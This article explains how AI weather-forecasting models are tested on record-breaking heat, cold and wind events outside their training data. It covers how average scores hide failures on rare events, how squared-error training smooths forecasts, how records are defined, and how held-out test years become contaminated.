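# How to test AI systems on rare events outside their training data

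## Forecasting systems, reference data and the problem of unseen events

A machine-learning model learns to make predictions from examples, and developers normally test it on examples they kept out of its training. If those examples resemble the training data, as they usually do, the score is a fair guide to everyday use. It is a much poorer guide to cases that are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. These cases are hard to test because they are rare, and they are often the ones where a wrong prediction does the most harm.

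Weather forecasting has become the main testing ground for this problem because its archives go back decades, forecasters can check each new forecast within days, and AI models can be compared with strong older systems that calculate the weather from physics. The results are in dispute. In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported that a physics-based model beat leading AI models on record heat, cold and wind (*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*), while studies from June and October 2026 found that AI models did better on many of the same kinds of extremes. After reviewing 73 peer-reviewed papers, Messori, Lau and colleagues argue that the choice of scores, reference data and cases explains much of the apparent disagreement (*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, 2026).

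### How the two kinds of model make a forecast

Both kinds start from an estimate of the current temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a three-dimensional grid covering the global atmosphere. A physics-based model then solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere to calculate its state a short time later, and repeats this step until it reaches the time of interest. This requires a supercomputer. Thunderstorms and other small processes can fit inside a single grid box, so modellers approximate them with simplified formulas called parametrisations.

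An AI weather model replaces the equations with a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula, *f*, with millions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. In the simplest case the network takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and returns an estimate of the state six hours later:

*x*(*t* + 6 h) ≈ *f*(*x*(*t*))

To set the network's parameters, a training program takes a past weather state from an archive, runs the network on it, and compares the output with the archived state six hours later. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, usually the average squared or absolute difference, and moves on to another date. The developers freeze the parameters after the program has made many passes through several decades of weather data. To forecast ten days ahead, they run the network 40 times, feeding each output back in as the next input.

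Real systems vary this scheme. Pangu-Weather uses separate networks for 6-hour and 24-hour steps and switches between them depending on how far ahead it is forecasting. WeatherNext 3 (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, *WeatherNext 3*, 2026) takes in two past states six hours apart and advances in six-hour blocks, so a 15-day forecast needs 60 steps.

The difference matters for unseen events because the equations of motion still hold on the hottest day ever measured, while a network has only the relationships it learned from past weather. Whether those relationships hold outside the range of that weather is an open question. Zhang and colleagues think that the models they tested essentially interpolate between historical patterns. Other researchers have found signs that AI weather models learn some real atmospheric dynamics, which might carry over to stronger events. In physics-based models too,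 parametrisations that work well in most conditions may do worse in extreme ones, as Messori and colleagues point out, but the output of these models is not limited to the range of past weather.

### Single forecasts, ensembles and lead time

A deterministic forecast gives one value for each place and time, such as 31 °C in Lyon on Thursday afternoon. An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts, called members, that together represent a probability distribution. If 10 of 50 members exceed 35 °C, the forecast probability of exceeding that temperature is about 20%. Centres that use physics-based models make ensembles by running their model from slightly different starting states. Some AI models produce them by adding random noise to the network, and their developers train them with a score that measures the quality of the whole distribution.

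Lead time is the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes. Researchers usually count it from the time of the starting state, which makes very short forecasts look more useful than they are. Rasp and colleagues put the delay between the starting state and the forecast's release at roughly seven hours for global forecasting systems, so a nominal six-hour forecast comes out about an hour after the moment it describes.

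The table lists the systems that recur in this research. The physics-based ones come from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (the European Centre), an intergovernmental organisation that runs the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). AI developers usually compare their models with its single high-resolution forecast, HRES. Details of the Google models come from the model history that Google publishes for developers.

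| System | Developer | Method | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | European Centre | Physics-based | One forecast, 0.1° grid |
| IFS ensemble | European Centre | Physics-based | 50 forecasts, 0.1° grid |
| FourCastNet | NVIDIA | AI | One forecast, six-hour steps |
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | AI | One forecast, 6- and 24-hour steps |
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | AI | One forecast, six-hour steps |
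| FuXi | Fudan University | AI | One forecast, six-hour steps |
| GenCast | Google DeepMind | AI | 50 forecasts, 12-hour steps |
| WeatherNext 2 | Google | AI | 64 forecasts, six-hour steps |
| WeatherNext 3 | Google | AI | 64 forecasts, hourly output |

GraphCast and Pangu-Weather also have "operational" versions, meant to run from the starting states that forecasting centres produce each day. These versions matter when a test has to compare AI and physics-based models fairly.

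### What stands in for the true weather

Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites sample the atmosphere unevenly, so forecasting centres fill the gaps by combining the observations with a short physics-based forecast. The result, called an analysis, is a best estimate of the atmosphere's state on a grid, and part of it is always model output. Most AI weather models train on analyses and start their forecasts from them, so they still depend on a physics-based model.

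ERA5 is the European Centre's reconstruction of past weather, made by running one fixed version of its model over decades of archived observations. It is the usual training data for AI weather models and a common reference for testing them. Its grid spacing is 0.25°, about 28 km at the equator, so each value describes a box of that size. A thermometer inside the box can easily show a record temperature on a day when the ERA5 value for the box is not a record.

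HRES-fc0 is the starting state of each HRES forecast, at lead time zero. It has a finer grid, at 0.1°, and comes from whichever version of the model was running that day. The European Centre released a new version in May 2026, so HRES-fc0 for 2020 and for late 2026 are not quite the same product. Rasp and colleagues note that the Centre typically checks its forecasts against another of its own analyses, a slightly different one with an extra processing step that mainly changes surface temperature.

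Analyses also have known biases, especially in rainfall and surface temperature. Zhang and colleagues left rain out of their test because ERA5 has large regional errors in rainfall. Station readings avoid some of these problems, but the stations cluster in Europe and North America and leave big gaps in places such as the Andes and the Himalayas. In most of this research, a "record" is therefore a record in ERA5 or HRES-fc0, which may not match a record measured on the ground.

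### Three meanings of "unseen"

Discussions of extreme weather tend to run three ideas together, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Some rare events are present in the training data. For example, a forty-year archive contains well over a hundred days that rank in the hottest 5% of summer days for a given place. Many published tests of "extremes" use such events. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers often set the threshold around the 95th percentile to have enough cases, and so mostly catch moderate extremes.

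Other events are record-breaking, which here means that a value is above the maximum or below the minimum for that place and calendar month in a fixed baseline period. The training data contain no such value from that place, but they may well contain one from somewhere else. A 40 °C afternoon would break the record in a cool coastal town, for example, but the archive contains many such afternoons in deserts. Zhang and colleagues mention the locally unprecedented rain that flooded Dubai in 2024. GraphCast predicted it well, possibly because it resembled earlier storms in other regions.

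Some events are unlike anything in the training data from any region. To test a model on such events, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed every major tropical cyclone from FourCastNet's training data, retrained the model and tested it on some of the strongest cyclones. The data still included extreme low pressure and strong winds, since storms outside the tropics produce both. But it no longer included the tight link between pressure and wind that is typical of strong tropical storms, and the retrained model failed the test. When the researchers removed the cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast strong storms there, though less well than with the full data.

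So a combination of values can be new even when each value is familiar. Counting broken records is therefore a convenient but imperfect way to find unfamiliar weather. A model can easily forecast some records because its training data include similar weather from other places, and some unfamiliar weather breaks no records.

A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the training data. The name plays on "black swan", an event that nobody saw coming, but scientists can describe a gray swan in advance. Writers use the term loosely. Sun and colleagues apply it both to the cyclones in their experiment and to events that are new to one region but common in others, though their results suggest that models handle the two quite differently.

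### Why unseen events matter for warnings

Governments base evacuations, heat alerts and flood warnings on forecasts a few days ahead. Zhang and colleagues observe that how well communities prepare depends on their experience of recent decades, so damage tends to be especially large when an event goes far past the old record. Warnings matter most for these events. A model that consistently pulls its forecasts towards familiar values will fail on them, and users who judge it by its everyday record will have little reason to expect the failure.

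Such days are also becoming more common. Messori and colleagues write that records now fall much more often than they would in a stable climate. The counts for 2020 give some idea of the imbalance: measured against 1979–2017, Zhang and colleagues found 162,751 heat records in ERA5 and 32,991 cold records, a ratio of about five to one. In a stable climate the two totals should come out roughly equal. (The ratio is not the rise in heat records itself, because warming also makes cold records rarer.)

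### AI models in use in late 2026

AI weather models are now part of routine forecasting. The European Centre launched an AI ensemble in July 2025, and an American one followed that December (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*). The US National Hurricane Center, which issues the official hurricane forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, first used AI models in real-time forecasting in the 2025 season. Its forecasters use them alongside physics-based models. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett called the two kinds highly complementary because they make different types of error.

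AI has had its clearest success in daily use with hurricane tracks. For 2025, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that Google DeepMind's model slightly beat the official Atlantic track forecasts at lead times of 12 to 72 hours, and beat them in the eastern Pacific at 48 to 120 hours. In 2026, its five-day track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones through 6 September, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle a month later. Lowry reports that the model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, three days ahead, while the European and American physics-based ensembles placed landfall too far west and at least a day too late.

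One season is a small sample, though. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts 10 named Atlantic storms in 2026, of which only Isaias became a hurricane. The people scoring the forecasts also have ties to the model. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) lists Cangialosi, Martinez and Hogsett as co-authors of the paper on its cyclone model, along with James Franklin, who compiled the 2026 track scores.

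Most of those scores are probably for earlier versions, because Google announced WeatherNext 3 only on 3 September. The new model takes in satellite images directly and issues a new forecast every hour. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) says that the model now supplies forecasts to Search, Maps and the Gemini app. Rasp and colleagues found that it predicted the tracks of storms from 2024 slightly but consistently more accurately than WeatherNext 2 did.

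Accurate forecasts of hurricane tracks are only weak evidence that a model can predict unseen events, because large-scale winds steer storms and the archive contains many examples of those winds. The cyclone model also trained on nearly 5,000 past storms. Rain forecasts are more relevant, but Rasp and colleagues scored the newest model's rain probabilities only for thresholds up to 4 mm in six hours, because heavier falls were too rare to score reliably. They left extreme rainfall to future work.

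## Why a good average score can hide failures on rare events

Developers usually report how many comparisons a new AI weather model won. GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 targets, a result that Messori and colleagues cite as typical of the field. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) reported that, for 2019 weather, GenCast did significantly better than the IFS ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 targets.

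A target here is one combination of variable, height and lead time, such as surface temperature five days ahead. For each target, researchers average the scores over the globe and all the test days, then see which model did better. The percentage shows how often a model won but not by how much. Many wins also overlap, because a model that forecasts temperature well at one height will probably do so at the next. Price and colleagues caution that their targets are not independent tasks.

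These counts are good evidence that the AI models do better in ordinary weather. The counts contain almost no information about record-breaking weather, because none of the 2,700 targets measures it separately and records are too rare to change an average much.

### How records disappear in the average

The test by Zhang and colleagues covered 244,450 land cells twice a day for all 366 days of 2020, which makes about 179 million cases. Only 162,751 of these, or about 0.09%, were heat records. Cold records made up about 0.02% and wind records about 0.03%.

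Suppose that a model is wrong by 1 K in every ordinary case and by 5 K in every heat record. (A kelvin, K, is the same size as a degree Celsius.) Its root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, is then

√(0.9991 × 1² + 0.0009 × 5²) ≈ 1.01 K

Without the large errors on records it would be 1.00 K. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, but the records still supply only about 2% of the total. (Zhang and colleagues also weight each cell by its area, which this calculation leaves out.)

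A difference of 0.01 K is much smaller than the usual gap between two models, so the overall ranking depends almost entirely on ordinary days. In an invented example, Model A is wrong by 0.9 K on ordinary days and 3 K on records, while Model B is wrong by 1 K on ordinary days and 2 K on records.

| Cases in the test | RMSE of Model A | RMSE of Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.90 K | 1.00 K |
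| Hottest 5% | 0.98 K | 1.03 K |
| Heat records only | 3.00 K | 2.00 K |

Model A looks 10% better overall, but its errors on records are 50% larger than Model B's. Those errors would have to reach almost 15 K before Model B scored better overall.

Zhang and colleagues found that GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES overall at most lead times, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking temperatures. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet failed on unseen cyclones without losing global accuracy.

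### Why a higher threshold only partly helps

Scoring only the hot days, such as those above the 95th percentile, can still favor Model A, as the middle row of the table shows. If researchers set that threshold separately for each place and month in the 2020 data, about 8.9 million cases would lie above it, and heat records would make up at most 1.8% of them. The middle row uses that share and assumes that each model does as well on ordinary hot days as on other days.

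The narrower test is more sensitive, though. Model A would now lose if its errors on records exceeded about 3.8 K, so the test would reveal a severe failure but could still miss a moderate one.

Price and colleagues went much further and tested GenCast up to the 99.99th percentile. It forecast heat beyond that threshold significantly better than the IFS ensemble at all lead times. This is strong evidence about very rare events, but even these have precedents. With four values a day, a one-in-10,000 value occurs about once every seven years, so a forty-year archive contains around six of them for each place. A record-breaking value has no precedent at that place, and a test at a higher percentile would still include values that do, unless the threshold exceeded the historical maximum.

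### What squared-error training rewards

Average scores matter twice, because many single-forecast AI models also learn by minimising one, the average squared error. For an uncertain outcome, the expected squared error of a forecast *c* is

variance of the possible outcomes + (*c* − their mean)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term. The second term is zero when *c* equals the conditional mean, which is the average outcome given what is known when the forecast is issued.

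A hypothetical town has a record high of 40 °C. In three days, there is a 70% chance of 34 °C and a 30% chance that hot air will bring 42 °C. Forecasting the conditional mean, 36.4 °C, gives an expected squared error of 13.4, compared with 19.2 for forecasting 34 °C and 44.8 for forecasting 42 °C. Training to minimise squared error therefore pushes the network towards 36.4 °C, a temperature that neither scenario produces and that does not indicate a possible record. If the hot air arrives, the forecast is 5.6 °C too low.

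That forecast is unbiased over many such days, because it is 2.4 °C too high on the other 70% of days, which offsets the low forecasts on the hot ones. The bias appears only when someone picks out the hot days afterwards. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an ideal conditional-mean forecast will underpredict extremes selected after the fact. Training on absolute error wouldn't help, because it rewards predicting the median, which is 34 °C in this example.

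Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive how much damping is best. Take a quantity that varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a forecast of it with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is lowest when σ = ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, a forecast with realistic swings (σ = 1) has an error of 0.80, and one that shrinks every swing to 60% of its size has an error of 0.64. When the correlation is below 0.5, the realistic forecast does worse than predicting the average every time, which has an error of 1.

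Small weather features become unpredictable first, so training damps them most, and the damping grows with lead time. As Subich and colleagues trained a coarse version of GraphCast, the strength of features about 400 km across closely followed the model's ability to predict them. In the full GraphCast model's five-day forecasts, features with a wavelength of about 1,250 km had lost a quarter of their energy, although the grid spacing is only about 28 km.

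The researchers then changed the training score to penalise errors in strength and position separately, and briefly retrained the model. By their estimate, the model's effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to about 160 km. Five days ahead, both versions predicted Hurricane Ian's position in 2022 to within about 125 km, but the original made the storm far too weak. Across that summer's tropical cyclones, the two versions had equal position errors, and the retrained one largely removed the original's extra bias towards weak storms.

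Much of the smoothing therefore comes from the training score, and a neural network can forecast without smoothing. But the retraining helped more with wind than with heat. Both versions already produced realistic temperature extremes when checked against weather stations, which suggests that smoothing explains missed wind peaks better than missed heat. Subich and colleagues also say they have not shown that the retrained model performs better on out-of-distribution weather.

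Averaging affects wind forecasts in a second way, because models usually predict wind as two components, west–east and south–north. Suppose a storm may pass on either side of a town, with equal chances of a 20 m/s wind from the west or from the east. The average of each component is zero, so the forecast is for calm air even though a 20 m/s wind is certain. In an early version of the *GenCast* paper, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found that GraphCast's wind speeds were much too low on average. GenCast, which calculates the speed separately for each ensemble member, had almost no such bias.

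### Two explanations for a muted forecast

When a model's forecast falls short of a record value, the forecast may be a sound average of uncertain outcomes, or the model may be unable to produce values beyond its training range. An overall RMSE cannot show which explanation is right, and researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, stress the first explanation. HRES describes one way the weather might develop, so it can reach or overshoot an extreme, whereas a network trained on squared error estimates the mean of the possible outcomes. In their view, comparing the two mistakes a difference in the type of forecast for a difference in quality.

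Zhang and colleagues accept that such networks predict the mean and smooth out sharp peaks. But they expect AI ensembles, which avoid the smoothing, to forecast record-breaking events poorly too, because they learn from the same historical data. Both explanations can be true, so a fair test of the training-data explanation has to use forecasts that don't smooth out extremes.

A muted forecast can still serve as a warning. In the example above, 36.4 °C is well above the 34 °C the town would otherwise expect, so a user who knew how the model behaves could recognize the danger. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite work by Biegert and colleagues, who used the same statistical method to adjust AI forecasts and HRES and found that the AI forecasts often contained more information about extremes.

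### The double penalty

Smoothing improves a forecast's score even more when the forecast might put an event in the wrong place. Suppose a small storm raises the wind speed by 10 m/s in one grid cell and does not change it in the neighbouring cells. The table gives the total squared error for four forecasts.

| Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Full-strength storm in the right cell | 0 |
| Full-strength storm one cell away | 200 |
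| Half-strength storm spread over both cells | 50 |
| No storm | 100 |

The misplaced storm is penalized 100 in the cell where the forecast missed the wind and another 100 in the cell where it wrongly predicted wind. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The blurred forecast is penalized only 25 in each cell and scores best of the three imperfect forecasts, even though its peak wind is half the true strength. Forecasting no storm also scores better than misplacing it, although the misplaced forecast would be far more useful to anyone preparing for damage.

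Smoothing complicates any RMSE comparison between a sharp physics-based forecast and a smooth AI one. In an early critique from the European Centre, *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, Bonavita (2023) concluded that Pangu-Weather's forecasts lacked the fidelity and physical consistency of physics-based ones, despite their good scores. Subich and colleagues warn that better-judged smoothing may look like forecasting skill in standard comparisons. They add that GraphCast's developers ran extensive checks with optimally blurred forecasts to show that smoothing did not account for all of the model's advantage.

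Pooling neighbouring cells before scoring can reduce the double penalty. Price and colleagues pooled over circles from 120 km to 3,828 km wide, using either the average or the maximum value in each circle. A forecast storm that is slightly out of place still counts if it falls inside the right circle, and taking the maximum reveals forecasts whose peaks are too low.

Besides GenCast, they built a single-forecast version of the model and made an ensemble from it by varying the starting state. This ensemble matched or beat the IFS ensemble on 82% of targets when scored cell by cell, but on only 50% when scored on the maximum in each circle. GenCast, whose members are as sharp as real weather maps, still beat the IFS ensemble on 97.6% of targets when scored on the maximum.

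GraphCast's headline count comes from single forecasts, so smoothing may have helped it. GenCast's uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a forecast distribution lies from the observed value. CRPS is best on average when the distribution is right, so an ensemble gains nothing from blurring its members. But GenCast's count still averages over the globe and a whole year, so record-breaking events are as diluted in it as in GraphCast's.

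### Good forecasts of extremes behind a poor average

Dilution can also hide good performance on rare events. Model B in the first table predicted records better, but anyone choosing by overall RMSE would have rejected it. Van Velthoven and colleagues found a real case in which two AI ensembles forecast wind worse than the IFS ensemble overall but better beyond the historical record. Small, frequent errors on calm days can give a model a poor average, and these errors may have little to do with how well it forecasts storms.

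Scoring only the extreme range has the opposite drawback. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that forecasts that differ only below the threshold get the same score. A model could therefore score well and still be unreliable on most days of the year, so they also report the ordinary CRPS.

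## Choosing the held-out years and defining a record

Records barely affect an average score, so a tester has to score them separately. This takes a fixed rule for what counts as a record and at least one held-out year, which developers don't use for training or model selection. The two choices depend on each other. A temperature above the 1979–2017 record is new to a model whose training data ends in 2017, but data through 2019 may include a higher one.

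### Listing the records

Zhang and colleagues start from ERA5 values of temperature 2 m above the ground and wind speed at 10 m, for 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC (in effect, Greenwich time) on every day from 1979 to 2017. For each land cell *g* and calendar month *m*, the heat record is the highest temperature in that sample:

*r*(*g*, *m*) = max *x*(*g*, *t*), over all times *t* in month *m* of 1979–2017

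Cold records use the lowest temperature, and wind records use the highest wind speed. The researchers leave out Antarctica, where some of the AI models behave oddly. Each threshold is the most extreme of about 4,700 values (39 years × 30 days × four times a day), and there are about 8.8 million thresholds in all.

They then freeze the thresholds, go through the test year at 00 and 12 UTC, and list every case in which

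*x*(*g*, *t*) > *r*(*g*, *m*(*t*))

where *m*(*t*) is the calendar month of time *t*. For cold records the value has to be lower than the threshold. For 2020 this gives the 162,751 heat records and 32,991 cold records mentioned earlier, plus 53,345 wind records.

These counts include each combination of cell and time separately, so one weather event can produce many records. If a cell has a July record of 38.2 °C and reaches 38.9, 39.6 and 38.5 °C on three successive days, it adds three heat records. A hot spell that does the same in 200 cells adds 600.

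The baseline starts in 1979 because the training data do. ERA5 itself goes back to 1940, so a "record" here may be lower than a temperature from the 1950s. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) tried adding the years 1959–1978 to the training data but dropped them because they made little difference. The short baseline is right for a test of extrapolation, because the test is whether a model can predict values beyond those in its training data.

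Monthly records also give a much larger sample than all-time records. In a stable climate, each year has a 1-in-40 chance of beating the previous 39, and monthly records give each cell 12 such chances a year instead of one. However, many monthly heat records aren't high temperatures in absolute terms. A January record of 14 °C may be ordinary for May in the same cell, so the training data would contain many such values from that cell, though none from January. The list therefore tests systems on warmth that is unusual for the season, and only some of its cases are dangerous heat.

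### Why the record stays frozen

A weather service would update the record each time it was broken, but Zhang and colleagues keep the 2017 value because the models do not learn during the test.

Suppose a cell's July record through 2017 is 38.2 °C, and the cell then reaches 40 °C in July 2019 and 39 °C in July 2020. The 2020 value belongs in the test because it is higher than any July value from that cell in a model's 1979–2017 training data, even though it isn't a record by the usual standard. Raising the threshold to 40 °C after 2019 would exclude it, and this would probably happen most often in the places that are warming fastest.

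A frozen threshold lets a long heatwave count many times. As a check, Zhang and colleagues kept only the largest exceedance for each cell and month, and the physics-based model still did better at almost all lead times.

### Seasons and hours

Defining records by calendar month creates an artefact in spring and autumn. Suppose a cell has an April record of 26 °C and reaches 27 °C on 30 April 2020. That breaks the monthly record, even if the cell has often been warmer in the first days of May. A reading of 24 °C on 2 April would not count, even if it were the highest ever for that time of year.

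Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a 31-day running window, which compares each day with the 15 days before and after it in all the baseline years. The window for 30 April runs from 15 April to 15 May, so to count as a record the 27 °C reading must also exceed the baseline temperatures from the first half of May. This cut the list for 2020 to 90,471 heat records and 18,054 cold records. About 70% of these records also broke the monthly record. If that share holds for heat alone, about 63,000 heat records pass both tests, and about 100,000 of the original 162,751 are records only because of where the month begins or ends.

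The running window seems the better definition for testing a neural network. GraphCast, for example, receives the time of year as a smooth cycle, so its input does not change abruptly between 30 April and 1 May. The physics-based model also did better on the shorter list, so the choice of definition did not affect the ranking.

The hours tested also affect which records are counted. Zhang and colleagues set their thresholds with four values a day but test only two of them, 00 and 12 UTC. The hottest part of the day is around 18 UTC in much of South America and around 06 UTC in Southeast Asia and eastern Australia. In these regions, a morning or evening temperature has to exceed an afternoon record to count, which probably explains why the main list has few or no records from them. More appeared when the researchers tested 06 and 18 UTC, and the ranking was again the same.

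Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using only 00 and 12 UTC for the baseline as well. When they revisited the 2020 forecasts, heat records made up 0.17% of their cases, compared with 0.09% in the original test, even though their baseline was two years longer. Their coarser 1.5° grid may explain some of the difference.

Wessel and colleagues use a third definition, with a separate threshold for each hour of the day. A midnight temperature of 27 °C can then be a record in a city where July afternoons reach 39 °C. They counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022, nearly four times the total that Zhang and colleagues found for 2020, though the year and the set of cells also differ. There is a good case for including warm nights because they are a health hazard, but the training data contain many higher temperatures from the same place and month at other hours.

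### Record depth

A margin of 1 K is large on a tropical coast, where temperatures hardly vary, and small in central Siberia. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore divide the margin by the local variability to get the record depth, *d*:

*d* = (*x* − *r*) / *s* for heat and wind

*d* = (*r* − *x*) / *s* for cold

Here *x* is the new value and *r* is the old record. To find *s* for heat in July, the researchers take the highest July value from each year from 1979 to 2021 and calculate the standard deviation of those 43 values. They do the same for wind, and use the lowest values for cold.

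In an invented example, an inland town has a July record of 40 °C and *s* = 1.5 K, and a tropical port has a record of 34 °C and *s* = 0.5 K.

| Place | Old record | New value | Margin | *s* | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inland town, July | 40 °C | 43 °C | 3 K | 1.5 K | 2 |
| Tropical port, July | 34 °C | 35 °C | 1 K | 0.5 K | 2 |
| Northern town, January cold | −20 °C | −26 °C | 6 K | 4 K | 1.5 |

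The first two records are equally deep, although one margin is three times the other. Zhang and colleagues use unscaled margins in kelvins or metres per second, so their results for the largest temperature margins probably come mostly from places with very variable weather.

Depth also gives testers a way to make the test harder in steps, by moving the threshold from *r* to *r* + *ks* and raising *k*. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the following numbers of cases in ERA5 for 2022:

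| Depth greater than | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (any record) | 5,129 | 1,665 | 2,971 |
| 0.5 | 1,772 | 764 | 1,437 |
| 1 | 610 | 446 | 688 |
| 2 | 28 | 203 | 200 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 157 | 115 |

Heat records were by far the most common, but only about 0.5% of them passed a depth of 2, compared with 12% of the cold records. That leaves only 28 deep heat records, some of which probably belong to the same heatwave.

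A warming trend spreads out the 43 yearly maxima, which increases *s* and makes new records look shallower where the trend is strong. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that their depths include this trend.

### Outside the range or outside the convex hull

A record is a value outside the range of one variable in the training data. Machine-learning researchers often use a broader definition of extrapolation, which covers any point outside the convex hull of the training data. The hull contains every weighted average of the training points, with no negative weights. With two variables, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points on a chart.

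Suppose that the training data for one cell consist of three days:

- 20 °C with a wind of 2 m/s
- 40 °C with a wind of 2 m/s
- 20 °C with a wind of 12 m/s

The hull is the triangle between these points. A day with 38 °C and a wind of 10 m/s is within the range of both variables but well outside the triangle, which reaches only 3 m/s at 38 °C. The day requires extrapolation by the hull definition, but the benchmark would leave it out because it breaks no record.

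Any value beyond the range is also outside the hull, because a weighted average is never larger than the largest number in it. Zhang and colleagues therefore call their definition the stronger one. Fewer cases meet it, but those that do are outside the training data by either standard, at least for that cell and month.

The hull works for two or three variables but not for the whole atmosphere. GraphCast describes the weather at one moment with about 236 million numbers, and 39 years of six-hourly data contain only about 57,000 such states. The hull of 57,000 points has at most 57,000 dimensions. Like a sheet of paper in a room, it fills almost none of the 236-million-dimensional space, so a new point will practically never fall within it. Every forecast would then count as extrapolation, even for ordinary weather. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar argument by Balestriero and colleagues,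 and add that computing a hull in so many dimensions is impractical.

The range definition has a similar problem if applied to the whole globe. The 2020 list contains 249,087 records at 732 times, an average of about 340 per time, so at a typical moment some places are outside their range. This makes it hard to call one global weather state familiar and another new. The list does identify individual places and times where the correct answer is outside the local range.

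Zhang and colleagues define extrapolation by how far the model's input is from its training inputs, but they choose their test cases by the value the model has to predict. The starting state five days before a heat record may look quite ordinary. The benchmark therefore tests most directly whether a model can predict values beyond the local range, and only indirectly how it handles unfamiliar input.

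### How a held-out year gets contaminated

Testers hold out whole years because weather changes slowly from one time step to the next. If they held out random days, the network would train on the states six hours before and after each test case, which would reveal much of the answer.

The order of the years also matters. Lam and colleagues trained their model on 1979–2015, used 2016–2017 to choose its design, and kept 2018–2021 for testing. Neither the researchers nor the training software had access to the test years until the design was final. Because all the test years came last, the model could not learn from weather that occurred after the date of a test forecast.

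Information about a test year can still reach the model indirectly. Developers rescale each variable before training, and if they include the test year when calculating the averages, the model gets some information about that year. Lam and colleagues used only 1979–2015 for this calculation. The starting states can also contain information from the future. An ERA5 analysis for 00 or 12 UTC includes observations from up to nine hours later, which gives a forecast that starts from it a small advantage that a live forecast could not have. HRES starts from an analysis that includes observations from only up to three hours later.

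Archived HRES forecasts avoid most of these problems because the European Centre issued them before the weather happened, so nobody could have tuned the model on the outcome. The AI forecasts for 2018 and 2020 are reconstructions that developers made years later, so a tester has to rely on the developers' account of which data they used to build the model.

### Training cutoffs and what each overlap does

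The table shows what each model was trained on, according to Zhang and colleagues, Van Velthoven and colleagues, and *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023). *WeatherBench 2* describes the public archive that supplied most of the forecasts. ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast are AI ensembles that run on a 1.5° grid, and GenCast-mini is a small version of GenCast. The last column gives each model's training years that fall after the record baseline ends.

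| Forecasts | Training data | Record baseline | Test year | Later years seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | ERA5, 1979–2017 | 1979–2017 | 2018, 2020 | None |
| Pangu-Weather operational | ERA5, 1979–2017 | 1979–2017 | 2020 | None |
| FuXi | ERA5, 1979–2017 | 1979–2017 | 2020 | None |
| GraphCast for 2018 | ERA5, 1979–2017 | 1979–2017 | 2018 | None |
| GraphCast for 2020 | ERA5, 1979–2019 | 1979–2017 | 2020 | 2018–2019 |
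| GraphCast operational | ERA5, then HRES-fc0 for 2016–2021 | 1979–2017 | 2020 | 2018–2021, including the test year |
| GenCast-mini | ERA5, 1979–2018 | 1979–2021 | 2022 | None |
| ArchesWeatherGen | ERA5 through 2018, with 2019 added in a second stage | 1979–2021 | 2022 | None |
| U-Cast | ERA5, 1979–2019 | 1979–2021 | 2022 | None |
| WeatherNext 2 | ERA5, then HRES-fc0, through 2021 | 1979–2021 | 2022 | None |

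The version of GraphCast that made the 2020 forecasts was trained on two years that the record baseline leaves out. If a cell reached 40 °C in July 2019 and 39 °C in July 2020, the 2020 value can count as a record even though the training data included a higher one. In a stable climate, the chance of beating the previous record is 1 in 40 with a 39-year baseline and 1 in 42 with a 41-year one, so adding the two years would remove about 5% of the cells and months with a record. The share is probably larger for heat records because the climate is warming.

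The two extra years may also have made the model more accurate in general. Lam and colleagues trained four versions of GraphCast, on data ending in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020, and tested them all on 2021. The versions with more recent data were better at forecasting the large-scale pressure pattern about 5 km up. GraphCast thus had an advantage over FuXi and Pangu-Weather in the 2020 test, so comparisons among the three AI models are not quite fair.

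The overlap is less of a problem for the comparison with HRES. It could only have helped GraphCast, which still did worse on records, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

The data used to train GraphCast's operational version include both of Zhang and colleagues' test years. After the main training, its developers fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller dataset) on HRES-fc0 for 2016–2021. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 2020, with HRES-fc0 as the reference, so the model had trained on the correct answers.

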